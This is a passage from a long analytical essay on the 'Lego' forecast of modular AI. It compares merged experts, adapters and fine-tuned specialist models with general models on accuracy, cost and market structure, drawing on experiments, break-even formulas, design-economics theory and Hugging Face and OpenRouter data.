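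*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. It added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished model. The table gives averages over seven kinds of test. "Mid-training" here means a long period of further pretraining on one subject before fine-tuning.

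| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 |
| Averaging specialists' weights, with mid-training | 6.5 |
| Averaging specialists' weights, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| Separate experts joined by a router | 49.1 |
| Retraining one model on everything, without mid-training | 47.8 |
| Retraining one model on everything, with mid-training | 50.5 |

Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and lowered no other score by more than half a point. Few experiments come closer to replacing one part of a model without affecting the rest. To replace one expert, the researchers had to retrain only that expert and the small router.

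The joined model also had drawbacks. It scored 38.7 for conversation, down from the original model's 48.9. It worked well only if at least four of the five experts processed every token, so it needed much more computation than one specialist. The router needed examples from every subject, which could be a problem for owners of private data. The makers could no longer leave all the shared layers frozen. With all of them frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, hardly better than a model without the training. Unfreezing some of them raised this to 46.4.

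### Gwern and a critic on composability

These results help settle an online argument between Gwern, a writer known for long essays on AI, and a critic. It began with the claim that AIs derived from one model would cooperate unusually well, partly because any fine-tuning of one could be applied to all the others. The critic replied that this works only if fine-tuned changes are composable, meaning that people can combine them and keep the benefits of each. As far as the critic could tell, they aren't composable.

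Gwern answered that ordinary training proves fine-tuned changes can be combined. When a developer trains a model on thousands of chips, each chip processes different data and computes its own change to the weights, and the system combines these changes. Many systems don't wait for every chip to have the latest weights. Gwern concluded that people are only arguing about how much efficiency is lost.

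The critic pointed out that those chips all draw on the same mixture of data. A model trained only on DNA sequences should predict DNA better than one of the same size trained on DNA and computer code. But once the two models have specialised, their weights differ, so a change that improves one may not improve the other. Gwern doubted that the DNA specialist would predict DNA better, and added that DNA specialists could still share changes among themselves.

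The experiments support Gwern when the copies stay close together. In distributed training, the system combines changes frequently, so each chip works out its next change from nearly the same weights as the others. A specialist trained alone takes thousands of steps without combining its changes with those of other copies, and its later changes are useful only together with its earlier ones. Morrison and colleagues found that averaging specialists after fairly short training gave a modest improvement on the original model, but averaging them after long training on different subjects produced a model that barely worked. The critic was therefore largely right about independently made specialists. People can still combine them, but keeping their weights separate and routing between them works much better.

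Gwern also described a fleet of copies that send difficult examples to a central group of computers, which keeps training one model and sends updates back. This avoids the merging problem because the copies share data instead of separate changes to the model. But this setup has one general model with one owner, so it gives little support to the modular forecast.

The critic's other argument for specialists was about capacity. A model first learns the patterns that most improve its predictions. English text contains a huge number of tiny patterns, such as how often "literally" comes before "crying" rather than "sobbing" in books from different periods. If DNA is only 1% of the training data, a general model may learn a great many of these before it learns something important about genomes. A DNA specialist would use all its capacity for DNA.

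The evidence is mixed on whether training one model on every subject crowds some of them out. When Morrison and colleagues retrained one model on everything, it matched the separate mathematics expert (55.9 against 55.8) and beat the code expert (59.6 against 50.4), so the other subjects don't seem to have crowded these out. However, another system, whose specialists could change all their weights during training, scored 62.1 on mathematics. These experiments also didn't test the critic's point about patterns that matter in a small part of the data, because mathematics and code are major subjects with plenty of data.

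### What the owner of the base decides

A company that uses adapters or joined experts gets much of what the Lego forecast predicts. It can add a speciality, replace one that works badly or remove one whose data it no longer has permission to use, usually without changing the others. But it can do this only within one family of models. The base model's maker chooses its size, its vocabulary and the data behind its general abilities, and a weakness in any of these affects every specialist. If the maker offers the model only as an online service, it also decides whether outsiders can train adapters.

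In *FlexOlmo*, training the public model took three days on 512 GPUs and used a trillion tokens, while each data owner trained on 50 billion. This smaller workload makes the arrangement attractive to small contributors, but they can't easily replace the base themselves. When its maker releases a better base, they face the same choice as the developers of Apple's adapters, even if a router joins their experts. Morrison and colleagues could upgrade any one expert with little compute, but upgrading the base model meant retraining all the experts.

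## Specialist and general models compared on accuracy and cost

A company that wants to check contracts or find damaged goods can send each contract or photograph to a general model with a sentence of instructions, instead of building a specialist model. The fourth premise of the Lego forecast is that specialists are accurate, cheap or fast enough to justify the extra work of building them.

Size and specialisation are different properties, though people often use "small" and "specialised" as if they meant the same thing. A small model not trained for a particular task is a cheap general model, and some specialised models have hundreds of billions of weights. Only a win by a model trained for the task directly supports the case for specialised models. A win by a small general model may just mean that the buyer should pay for a cheaper general model.

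### The argument for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that small models should handle most of the requests that AI agents send to language models. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

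The first is that small models are capable enough. An agent mostly sends its language model narrow requests, such as choosing a tool or summarising a familiar kind of document. Its developers write long prompts that confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model fine-tuned for those prompts should suffice. Belcak and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Those two models are now old, but *Exstill* (2026), a report promoting a new processor, cites a more recent model with 8 billion weights that beat one with 402 billion at choosing among tools.

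Second, they claim that small models suit agents better. Other software has to read the model's output, and a general model occasionally answers in the wrong format. A small model trained on one format should make this mistake less often. Fine-tuning it takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can correct a fault overnight. The agent's logs also supply training examples.

Third, Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10–30 times cheaper to run than one with 70–175 billion.

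They also answer several objections, including the claim that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They reply that the research behind this claim leaves out fine-tuning, and that a small model can use more computing on each answer. They add that agents break jobs into steps so simple that broader understanding hardly helps. This last point depends on the forecast's first premise, that work divides cleanly into parts.

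Another objection is that a large central service could be cheaper overall. It is easier to keep one general model fully used than many specialists, and its customers don't need staff to run it. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a valid view and say that "the jury is still out". They also accept that the industry's head start with general models could decide the matter.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that specialist models could reliably handle about 60%, 40% and 70% of their requests. They based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent does, and didn't replace any of the models to check.

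### A test in a working system

In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 280 cases from their home-automation system. The system makes five kinds of request to a model: sorting what the user says, labelling the type of action, choosing commands for devices, planning automations and writing the code to run them. Seven of the models ran on the researchers' own machine, and the other two were Anthropic models used through the company's paid service.

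The best local model overall, Google's Gemma4 26B, got 90.7% right, compared with 95.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. The difference was statistically clear only for writing code, where Gemma scored 80% and Sonnet 100%. Sonnet may also be better at choosing device commands, where it got five of the 116 cases right that Gemma got wrong, and the reverse never happened.

The researchers then ran the live system on 46 requests, and a person judged the results. With Sonnet doing everything, 40 requests succeeded. With Sonnet doing only the planning and coding, 39 succeeded for 28% of the price. With local models doing everything, 36 succeeded. The saving was large because the most expensive step, choosing device commands, wasn't the hardest. That step accounted for 81% of the spending on Sonnet in the earlier test because each of its prompts listed all the devices in the building.

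This supports much of what Belcak and colleagues say about agents, but it isn't evidence in favour of specialist models, because Kasnesis and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the local models. They also counted local requests as free, which leaves out the cost of hardware and electricity.

Some of the small models would have been unsafe to use. One issued commands in response to 87% of requests for devices that the building didn't have. Across all the models, about three-quarters of such commands went to a different device that did exist. Size was a poor predictor of this kind of reliability, and a model with 4 billion weights chose commands less accurately than one with 2 billion from the same family. A developer who wants to save money with a small model has to test each candidate on each kind of request.

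### What training for the task can add

Fine-tuned specialists do especially well when the task has a fixed set of possible answers. One such task is relation extraction, in which a model reads a passage and identifies how people, places or organisations are related, for example that one person employs another. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights for this task. It averaged 0.83 on a scale that penalises both missed and invented relations, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66. An older kind of text encoder, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, also beat both general models, so Christou and Tsoumakas credit the training rather than the small size.

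The general models received a short instruction and no examples, while a fine-tuned model learns each dataset's conventions about what counts as a relation from thousands of labelled examples. A longer prompt with examples would probably have closed some of the gap. But companies also have their own conventions, and a specialist model that has learned them is useful.

*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of 1–8 billion weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025. The models read a description of a patient arriving at an emergency department.

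| Task | Best fine-tuned small model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level of urgency | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Level of urgency, allowing one level too urgent | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Which specialists should see the patient | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.4% |

The small models' scores are slightly inflated, because each is the best of 24 combinations of model and training method. The test set had only about 418 patients, so the lead on exact urgency is about 14 patients. The general model was clearly ahead on diagnosis, which has far more possible answers than the other tasks. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company might still choose the small models for the first three tasks, where the scores are close.

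Training for a task can also teach a model a shortcut. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested whether models could identify posts from an online forum about anxiety. A leading general model scored 0.846, and a specialised encoder with 110 million weights scored 0.831. But 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it. When the researchers deleted such words, the general model's score fell the least, by 8.6 points, and that of a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion weights fell the most, by 25.4 points. An early-warning system would be most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition, and ordinary test scores exaggerate how well a specialised model would find them.

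### Specialists for images, sound and measurements

Some of the best specialist models don't work mainly with text. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), radiologists using a specialised AI system detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. The system didn't increase false alarms. Few AI systems of any kind have evidence this good. However, the trial compared the system with ordinary screening, not with a general model, so it doesn't show which kind of AI would do better.

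Protein structure prediction is another strong case for specialist models. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind network, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A general model can work with a specialist like this instead of competing with it, by helping a biologist decide which protein to study and then running the specialist as a tool.

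*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a family of specialist medical models from Google that did better on medical images than much larger general models. The smallest has 4 billion weights and needed about 500 times less computing than the model in the comparison that needed the most.

*Interfaze* (Khurdula, Agarwal and Khemlani, 2026) combines specialist and general models. Small networks that read documents, find objects and recognise speech feed their representations into a language model, which writes the answer. The system can also skip the language model and return only the text on a page, for example. It scored 70.7% on a test of reading text in images, compared with 63.9% for the best of five general models. Its lead was only one point on graduate-level science questions, where small perception networks have less to contribute.

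Khurdula and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which sells the system they tested. The general models they compared it with were all similarly priced, so the results don't show how it would do against the most expensive ones. On speech, JigsawStack's system got 2.4% of words wrong, compared with 4.0% for a general model and 1.7% for a dedicated speech system. These results support using specialised networks for perception, but they don't show that buyers can assemble such a system from parts, because the company trained the perception networks itself and connected them to its own language model.

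Specialists can also do well on visual puzzles. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small model with task training beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in all three visual settings. GPT-5.5 beat the small model in two text settings, including algebra, where it scored 94.8% against 90.4%. The researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, which probably held back the general models more, since they often do better when they can reason at length.

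### Where general models do better

Medicine has the longest record of comparisons between specialist and general models. In February 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reported that clinical models with 345 million weights outperformed the general models of the time, which were given only instructions and examples. That November, Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* reported that GPT-4, with careful prompting, easily beat Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions. The two papers used different tests, so the second result doesn't refute the first, and all of these models are now outdated.

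*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini got 97.4% of medical licensing questions right, while the two products got 89.6% and 88.4%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

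The companies behind both products objected, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute. Peer reviewers had warned that the answers to these public tests might have been in the general models' training data. The researchers therefore added 100 real questions from doctors and had physicians rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general models again scored higher. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which they deny. OpenEvidence did better in a later preprint, but the company had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

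The physicians' ratings are the best evidence in this dispute, and the general models did better in them. The ratings may partly reflect fluent writing, though, and nobody has shown that either kind of system improves patients' health.

Specialists have also done badly in education and science. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and two made for education, one with 235 billion weights. Neither specialist came first in either of the two groups of teaching tasks. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about real experiments, four science models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The specialists may have started from weaker base models, so these comparisons don't show that the extra training was useless. But for a buyer choosing among existing models, these results favour the general ones.

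*PsychiatryBench* found that which models did better depended on the type of question. A MedGemma model beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. On two tasks that were more open-ended, including writing treatment plans, it scored 81.7% and 87.7%, while the leading general models scored about 96%.

General models have also taken over some work that once seemed to need a specialised design. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general Gemini model worked from the problems in ordinary English and scored 35, enough for gold. An experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score. This was only partly a shift from specialised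 to general systems, because both of the 2024 systems contained language models and DeepMind gave the 2025 Gemini extra training in mathematics.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of two other general models. The index doesn't include specialists trained for each project. Building them would hardly make sense, because freelance projects are often one-off jobs and nobody could spread the cost of a specialist over many repetitions.

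### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but general methods such as search and learning work better in the long run because they keep improving as computing gets cheaper. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Many people see the same pattern in language models, where a company spends a year making an excellent medical model and then a general model trained with far more computing does better. Med-PaLM 2 seems to fit. On this view, specialised models can lead for a while but are usually a bad investment.

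One reply is that fine-tuning is also learning from data. Sutton mainly objected to knowledge that researchers put in by hand, such as rules about good chess positions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a million contracts is using a general method on a narrower set of examples, without writing any rules about contracts.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a network with 14 billion weights that researchers trained heavily on programming problems, without any pretraining. It solved 51% of the problems in a competitive programming test. The same kind of network with full pretraining and the same task training solved 60%, while a pretrained model without the task training solved less than 9%. On this test, training for the task mattered much more than pretraining. But the networks without pretraining did badly when tested on a subject outside their task training.

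I find no contradiction here.

The bitter lesson counts against dividing up a problem by hand and against expensive training that the next general model will make unnecessary. It counts much less against brief fine-tuning, which a developer can repeat whenever a better base model appears.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) similarly advises political scientists to fine-tune the latest general model. Researchers once gained a lot by pretraining their own encoder on texts about conflict, because the general encoder BERT had been trained on only about 3.3 billion tokens. But newer general models have been trained on far more text, including more of the specialised vocabulary.

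A general model can sometimes match a specialist when given the right documents. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of medical reviews that combine several studies. When the models worked from memory, an automated judge rated MedGemma's conclusions higher than those of Gemma, the general model it is built on. When both could read relevant material, there was no significant difference.

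### Specialists that learn from general models

Many good specialist models exist only because a general model helped to train them. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) notes that distillation lets small models acquire abilities from large ones. Belcak and colleagues include distillation in their method for converting an agent to small models. The developer records 10,000–100,000 of the agent's requests and answers, removes private data, groups similar requests, and fine-tunes a small model for each group. The developer repeats the process as the work changes.

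General models also write many of the labels that researchers use to train and test specialist models. In the emergency department study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the "correct" list of medical specialists for each patient using the final diagnosis, which the models in the test didn't receive. This explains how a small model could beat Sonnet at matching Sonnet's own answers. In Christou and Tsoumakas's study, the fine-tuned models had their biggest lead on fiction that GPT-4o had labelled.

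This dependence weakens the idea that specialists could replace general models altogether. But a company doesn't have to keep paying for a general model at the same rate. At $0.01 each, 100,000 training answers cost $1,000, and the specialist can then handle millions of requests. The company needs the general model again when the task changes or it wants to correct the specialist's mistakes.

### When a specialist pays for itself

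Suppose a specialist costs F to build, and each query costs c_g with a general model and c_s with the specialist. If both are equally accurate, the specialist pays for itself after N queries:

N = F / (c_g − c_s)

If a specialist model costs $20,000 to build and $0.0005 per query, and the general model costs $0.01 per query, the specialist recovers its building cost after N queries, where N is about 2.1 million. If the general model's price falls to $0.002, N rises more than sixfold to about 13.3 million, even though the specialist still costs only a quarter as much per query.

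Upkeep makes this harder. Somebody has to check the specialist, collect new examples and retrain it. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, recommend refreshing adapters every week using recent failures. If upkeep costs U a year and the company makes q queries a year, the time to break even in years is

T = F / (q(c_g − c_s) − U)

With 3 million queries and $10,000 of upkeep a year, the specialist pays for itself in about 13 months at the general model's original price. At the lower price, it saves only $4,500 a year before upkeep, so it never pays for itself. The company would need more than 6.7 million queries a year just to cover the upkeep.

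The specialist's low price per query also depends on a busy server. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, it must handle 4,000 queries an hour for each to cost $0.0005. A company with 3 million queries a year averages about 340 an hour, so each would cost about $0.006 on a GPU of its own. Belcak and colleagues accepted this objection about central services. Companies can avoid this problem by renting space on a server that runs many customers' adapters on one base model.

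Mistakes can matter more than any of these costs. If the specialist gets one more answer in 100 wrong than the general model does, and each mistake costs $1 to fix, the extra mistakes add $0.01 per query, which is more than the $0.0095 the specialist saves. If the specialist instead gets one fewer answer in 100 wrong, it saves $0.0195 per query and pays for itself after about 1 million queries, not counting upkeep.

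*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) shows how small the savings can be. It puts the cost of 10,000 diagnostic cases a year at $72 with a specialised medical model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calls the difference "material". At those prices, a specialist model that cost $20,000 to build would take over 500 years to pay for itself against Claude. This saving is not a good reason for a hospital to run its own model, though there might be others, such as privacy.

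A specialist also has to compete with cheap general models. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the price and accuracy of 12 models on medical questions. Among the models that offered the best accuracy for their price, accuracy rose by 22 points as the price went from $0.05 to $0.27 per thousand questions. The next sevenfold increase in price added only 1.5 points. The $0.27 model costs $0.00027 per question, less than the specialist in the example. These prices are for short exam questions, and most of the smaller models remained well below expert level. But where a cheap general model is good enough, a specialist can't pay for itself through lower prices.

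### Choosing between them

A specialist model is the better choice when a company has millions of similar requests, a short list of possible answers and plenty of reliable labels. The task should also stay the same long enough for the company to recover its costs. Counting people on a loading bay fits this description, and the camera can run a small model itself instead of sending video elsewhere. Specialists also have an advantage when the sensor is unusual or an answer has to arrive within milliseconds.

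General models suit work that varies from one request to the next, including most one-off projects. Sharma and Mehta, who favour small models for most agent work, still recommend large ones for combining information from many sources, repairing code across a large project, and making safety-critical judgements in unfamiliar conditions. A general model is also a sensible starting point for a new product, because the company can test demand before paying for a specialist model.

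Many users will want both specialist and general models. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple things, such as a drug dose, and asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

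## Who would make, sell and maintain the parts

A company that builds a specialist model still needs an encoder or base model to build it from, and someone has to keep supplying it. The fifth premise of the Lego forecast is that a market will supply these parts.

The best-known economic case for such a market comes from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School, who studied how the computer industry came to consist of many firms making separate components. Their book *Design Rules* (2000) treats each part of a modular product as an option, because a designer can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

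### The value of being able to keep the old part

Suppose a team redesigns a whole product. Let X be the value of the new version minus the value of the old one, and suppose X follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If X turns out negative, the team keeps the old version and loses only the cost of the attempt. Its expected gain is

E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

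Now suppose the product has j independent modules of equal importance, and the team tries one new version of each. The modules' variances add up to the variance of the whole, so each module has a standard deviation of σ/√j and an expected gain of 0.40σ/√j. The total is

j × 0.40σ/√j = 0.40σ√j

With 25 modules, each trial gains 0.08σ on average, but together they gain 2.0σ, which is five times (the square root of 25) as much as one trial of the whole design. About half of the new modules will be worse than the old ones, and a team with a modular product can discard those instead of having to take the bad changes with the good, as it would with a single-piece product. Gaynor and Bradner apply this square-root rule to internet standards in *Using Real Options to Value Modularity in Standards*.

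*From Manufacturing to Design* (2007), a history of Clark's research, gives a much bigger figure. It describes a thought experiment by Baldwin and Clark in which going from one module to 25, roughly what IBM did with its System/360 computers in the 1960s, could make a system 25 times as valuable. The extra value probably comes from trying more versions of each module. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* writes the expected best of 25 trials as Q(25), which is about 1.97 standard deviations. Trying 25 versions of each of the 25 modules would therefore gain about 5 × 1.97σ = 9.8σ, or 25 times 0.40σ. But 25 attempts at the whole product would gain 1.97σ, so splitting the design still accounts for only a factor of five.

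This is a good argument for a market, in which 25 firms might each make a version of a damage detector, because a single firm would rarely pay for that many versions.

### Where the square root fails

The rule assumes that the modules succeed or fail independently. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, call this assumption convenient but unrealistic. They found that if the modules' values move together perfectly and carry the same risk as the whole system, splitting the design is worthwhile only if the modules are cheaper to make or worth more.

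Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage. If every pair of modules has a correlation of ρ, and the uncertainty of the whole stays the same, the expected gain becomes

0.40σ √(j / (1 + (j − 1)ρ))

With 25 modules and a correlation of only 0.2, this is 0.83σ instead of 2.0σ. Task models that share an encoder could easily be this correlated. If a new encoder handles dim light badly, most of the heads retrained on it will get worse together.

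A module's value can also depend on which version of another module it works with. For example, a warehouse had corrected its counts for the errors of its old people detector, so a better detector made the counts wrong. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) simulated designers who divide a product too finely. They kept revising the same modules, because a change to one disrupted another, and fixing the second disrupted the first.

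Testing costs money too. If testing each new module costs c, the net gain from j modules is 0.40σ√j − cj. When c is 0.05σ, the net gain peaks at about 0.8σ with 16 modules and falls to zero with 64. If engineers have to test every pair of modules together, 25 modules require 300 tests. At 0.01σ each, those tests would cost 3.0σ, more than the 2.0σ that the modules gain. A published contract like Bagheri's would be valuable mainly because it would make those pairwise tests unnecessary.

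Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, say the value of a module's options depends on how much better a new version might be, how much an experiment costs, and how visible the module is, meaning how far other modules depend on it. A task head is cheap to train and no other part depends on it, whereas an encoder is expensive to train and other parts do depend on it. A better encoder could be worth a great deal, but the theory predicts many experiments with heads and adapters and few with the encoders and base models underneath them.

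### Few encoders, many heads

The cost of training also favours a small number of encoder makers. Meta's DINOv3 project took about 9 million GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $18 million, not counting salaries. An extra copy of the finished encoder costs almost nothing. A single supplier serving 1,000 companies could therefore recover its computing costs by charging each company $18,000. If ten suppliers each spent $18 million and split those customers equally, each would have to charge $180,000. A supplier with more customers than the others could undercut them until they gave up.

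However, Meta published its method, so a rival can skip many of the failed experiments. The final training run took only about 61,000 GPU-hours, or $122,000. A few makers are therefore most likely to control the supply of encoders when they keep their methods secret.

Having separate firms make the parts doesn't guarantee low prices either. Suppose that at a total price of P thousand dollars, 100 − P companies will buy an encoder and a head. A firm that sells both earns most by charging 50. If one firm has a monopoly on encoders and another on heads, each earns most by charging about 33, so the buyer pays about 67. Competition between makers of the same part lowers prices. Clark, Woodard and Baldwin (2003), in *The Pricing and Profitability of Modular Clusters*, argue that the two effects can cancel out, so that a cluster of firms could in theory charge and earn as much as "one big firm".

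In AI, it is more likely that many firms would make heads and only one would make the encoder. Competition would push the price of heads down towards the small cost of making them. The encoder's maker could then charge nearly the full 50 and would take most of the profit, even if the market had thousands of suppliers.

Users may also choose the same encoder or base model without being forced to. An adapter works only with the base it was made for, so a developer has good reason to pick the base that already has the most adapters, tools and worked examples. Each new adapter makes that base more attractive to the next developer. One company could also make all the parts, and *From Manufacturing to Design* points out that a monopoly can have a perfectly modular product.

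### Who pays for upkeep

When customers pay for the shared encoder, as they do for Google's text encoders, the supplier has an income and a reason to fix faults. But customers who use the encoder only as an online service can't keep it running if the supplier withdraws it.

Companies that build on a shared encoder have more protection if its weights are openly released. A company that has downloaded DINOv3 can keep using the weights, and the heads built on them, for as long as it likes. But Meta has no duty to make a successor. Companies usually release models for free because it helps another part of their business, for example by attracting developers or improving a tool they also use, and they may stop when it no longer helps.

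Releasing an encoder is better than releasing only its output. Google's AlphaEarth output is free, but a mapmaker can't use it to make next year's crop map unless Google publishes next year's output. Users of the open OlmoEarth encoder can run it on new satellite images even if the Allen Institute stops supporting it.

A government or charity could also pay for an encoder as a public good. If keeping one up to date cost $1.8 million a year, a tenth of the computing bill for the DINOv3 project, a thousand users could cover that for $1,800 each. But if the encoder is free, users get it whether or not they contribute, so many will leave the bill to someone else.

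Volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software, but they are more likely to contribute heads and adapters than to look after the encoder. *From Manufacturing to Design* reports Baldwin and Clark's finding that software attracts more voluntary effort when its design is more modular, because people can improve one piece at a time. A volunteer can correct one faulty function in a program and leave the rest alone, but an encoder isn't modular on the inside, so correcting how it handles X-rays can disrupt every head.

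Many users wouldn't want frequent new versions. The company with 300 models on one encoder would spend $2.4 million on retraining after each incompatible update, more than the $1.8 million the supplier spends on upkeep for everybody. Such a company would probably pay for long-term support of an old version, and only occasionally for a new one.

### Two million models on Hugging Face

The largest public record of shared parts is on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models there and used the links that uploaders had recorded to draw family trees connecting each model to the one it was made from. Some trees span nearly 40 generations.

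One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants. Five are fine-tuned, and the other 13 are quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. Counting every descendant as a new specialist would therefore greatly exaggerate how much specialising goes on. Laufer and colleagues also found that merged models are much rarer than the other kinds.

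The most downloaded model on the site was a small, specialised image classifier that detects explicit pictures. This fits the evidence that specialised models do well at simple visual tasks with few possible answers.

The parts are often poorly documented. About a third of the models had no description. When both a parent model and its descendant had descriptions, the descendant's was about half as long on average. About 30% of derived models had descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated". With each generation, buyers may find less information about what data a part was trained on or where it fails.

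The record has large gaps because it leaves out closed models, models that companies fine-tune and keep private, and any link that an uploader didn't record. Hugging Face provides strong evidence that people will make and give away huge numbers of adapted models, but little evidence about whether anyone can earn a living from them, because the record doesn't cover sales.

### What customers pay to run

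*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to over 300 language models. By late 2025, open models handled about a third of the tokens. Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share to larger ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models.

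This is weak evidence against a forecast of many small models, because OpenRouter is a poor place to count them. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* disputes the apparent decline. Aubakirova and colleagues themselves point out that people often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter doesn't record their use, and accept that total use of small models may have grown.

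Counting tokens also favours large models. A single programming request often includes more than 20,000 tokens of input, as many as 200 requests of 100 tokens each. A factory camera that checks a million parts a day sends no tokens to OpenRouter. The data end in November 2025 and record each model's size, but not whether it was trained for a particular task.

OpenRouter's figures are better evidence about concentration. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of the tokens that open models handled. A year later no open model had more than about a quarter, and some newcomers had reached heavy use within weeks, so users clearly weren't locked in. But switching between models that exchange text is much easier than replacing an encoder with 300 heads attached, so the market for encoders could stay concentrated even while the market for language models is highly competitive.

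The same data include a small success for recombined parts. TNG, a German company that makes models by combining the weights of several DeepSeek models, ranked eighth among makers of open models, with 1.13 trillion tokens. The parts all came from one model family, as in the merging experiments.

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia predicted in *Does one large model rule them all?* that specialised systems would win the most valuable work and general models would handle the long tail of less valuable jobs. Their first example of valuable work was coding assistants. By November 2025, programming made up more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's general models had received more than 60% of programming spending for most of the period studied. Raghu and colleagues could reply that a coding assistant is a specialised system, with its own tools and instructions,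 even if the model inside it is general. That defends their forecast, but a general model with special instructions isn't the kind of specialised component that modular AI would be built from.

They also predicted that companies with valuable private data will want to protect it, so they will build specialists in-house or with a chosen partner. If the prediction is right, a great many specialists could never go on sale.

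There is little evidence on how many companies fine-tune models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that only 9% of the models its respondents used in production were fine-tuned. That figure is now old, and a survey of generative AI buyers would miss many older kinds of specialised models, such as fraud detectors.

The leading laboratories mostly sell whole models in several sizes. In November 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.2 above its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol. A customer can choose a cheaper model but can't buy the part of Claude that processes images and attach it to something else. Text embeddings are the main exception, though Google sells only the numbers its encoder produces and keeps the encoder. The laboratories have little reason to start selling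 parts separately, because a customer who bought only the image encoder might then buy a rival's language model.

### Permission to build a specialist

A developer who has found a suitable base model also needs permission to use it. More than 60% of the licences that uploaders reported on Hugging Face were permissive, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people change and sell a model with few conditions. Some of the most popular base models have stricter terms. The licence for Google's Gemma that Laufer and colleagues examined requires developers to pass its terms on to anyone who receives a model made from Gemma, and forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots.

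Developers often drop such terms. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 links between a model and its descendant, usually to a looser one. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache or MIT, neither of which contains those restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. A company that buys a descendant and relies on its stated licence could break the original maker's terms without knowing it.

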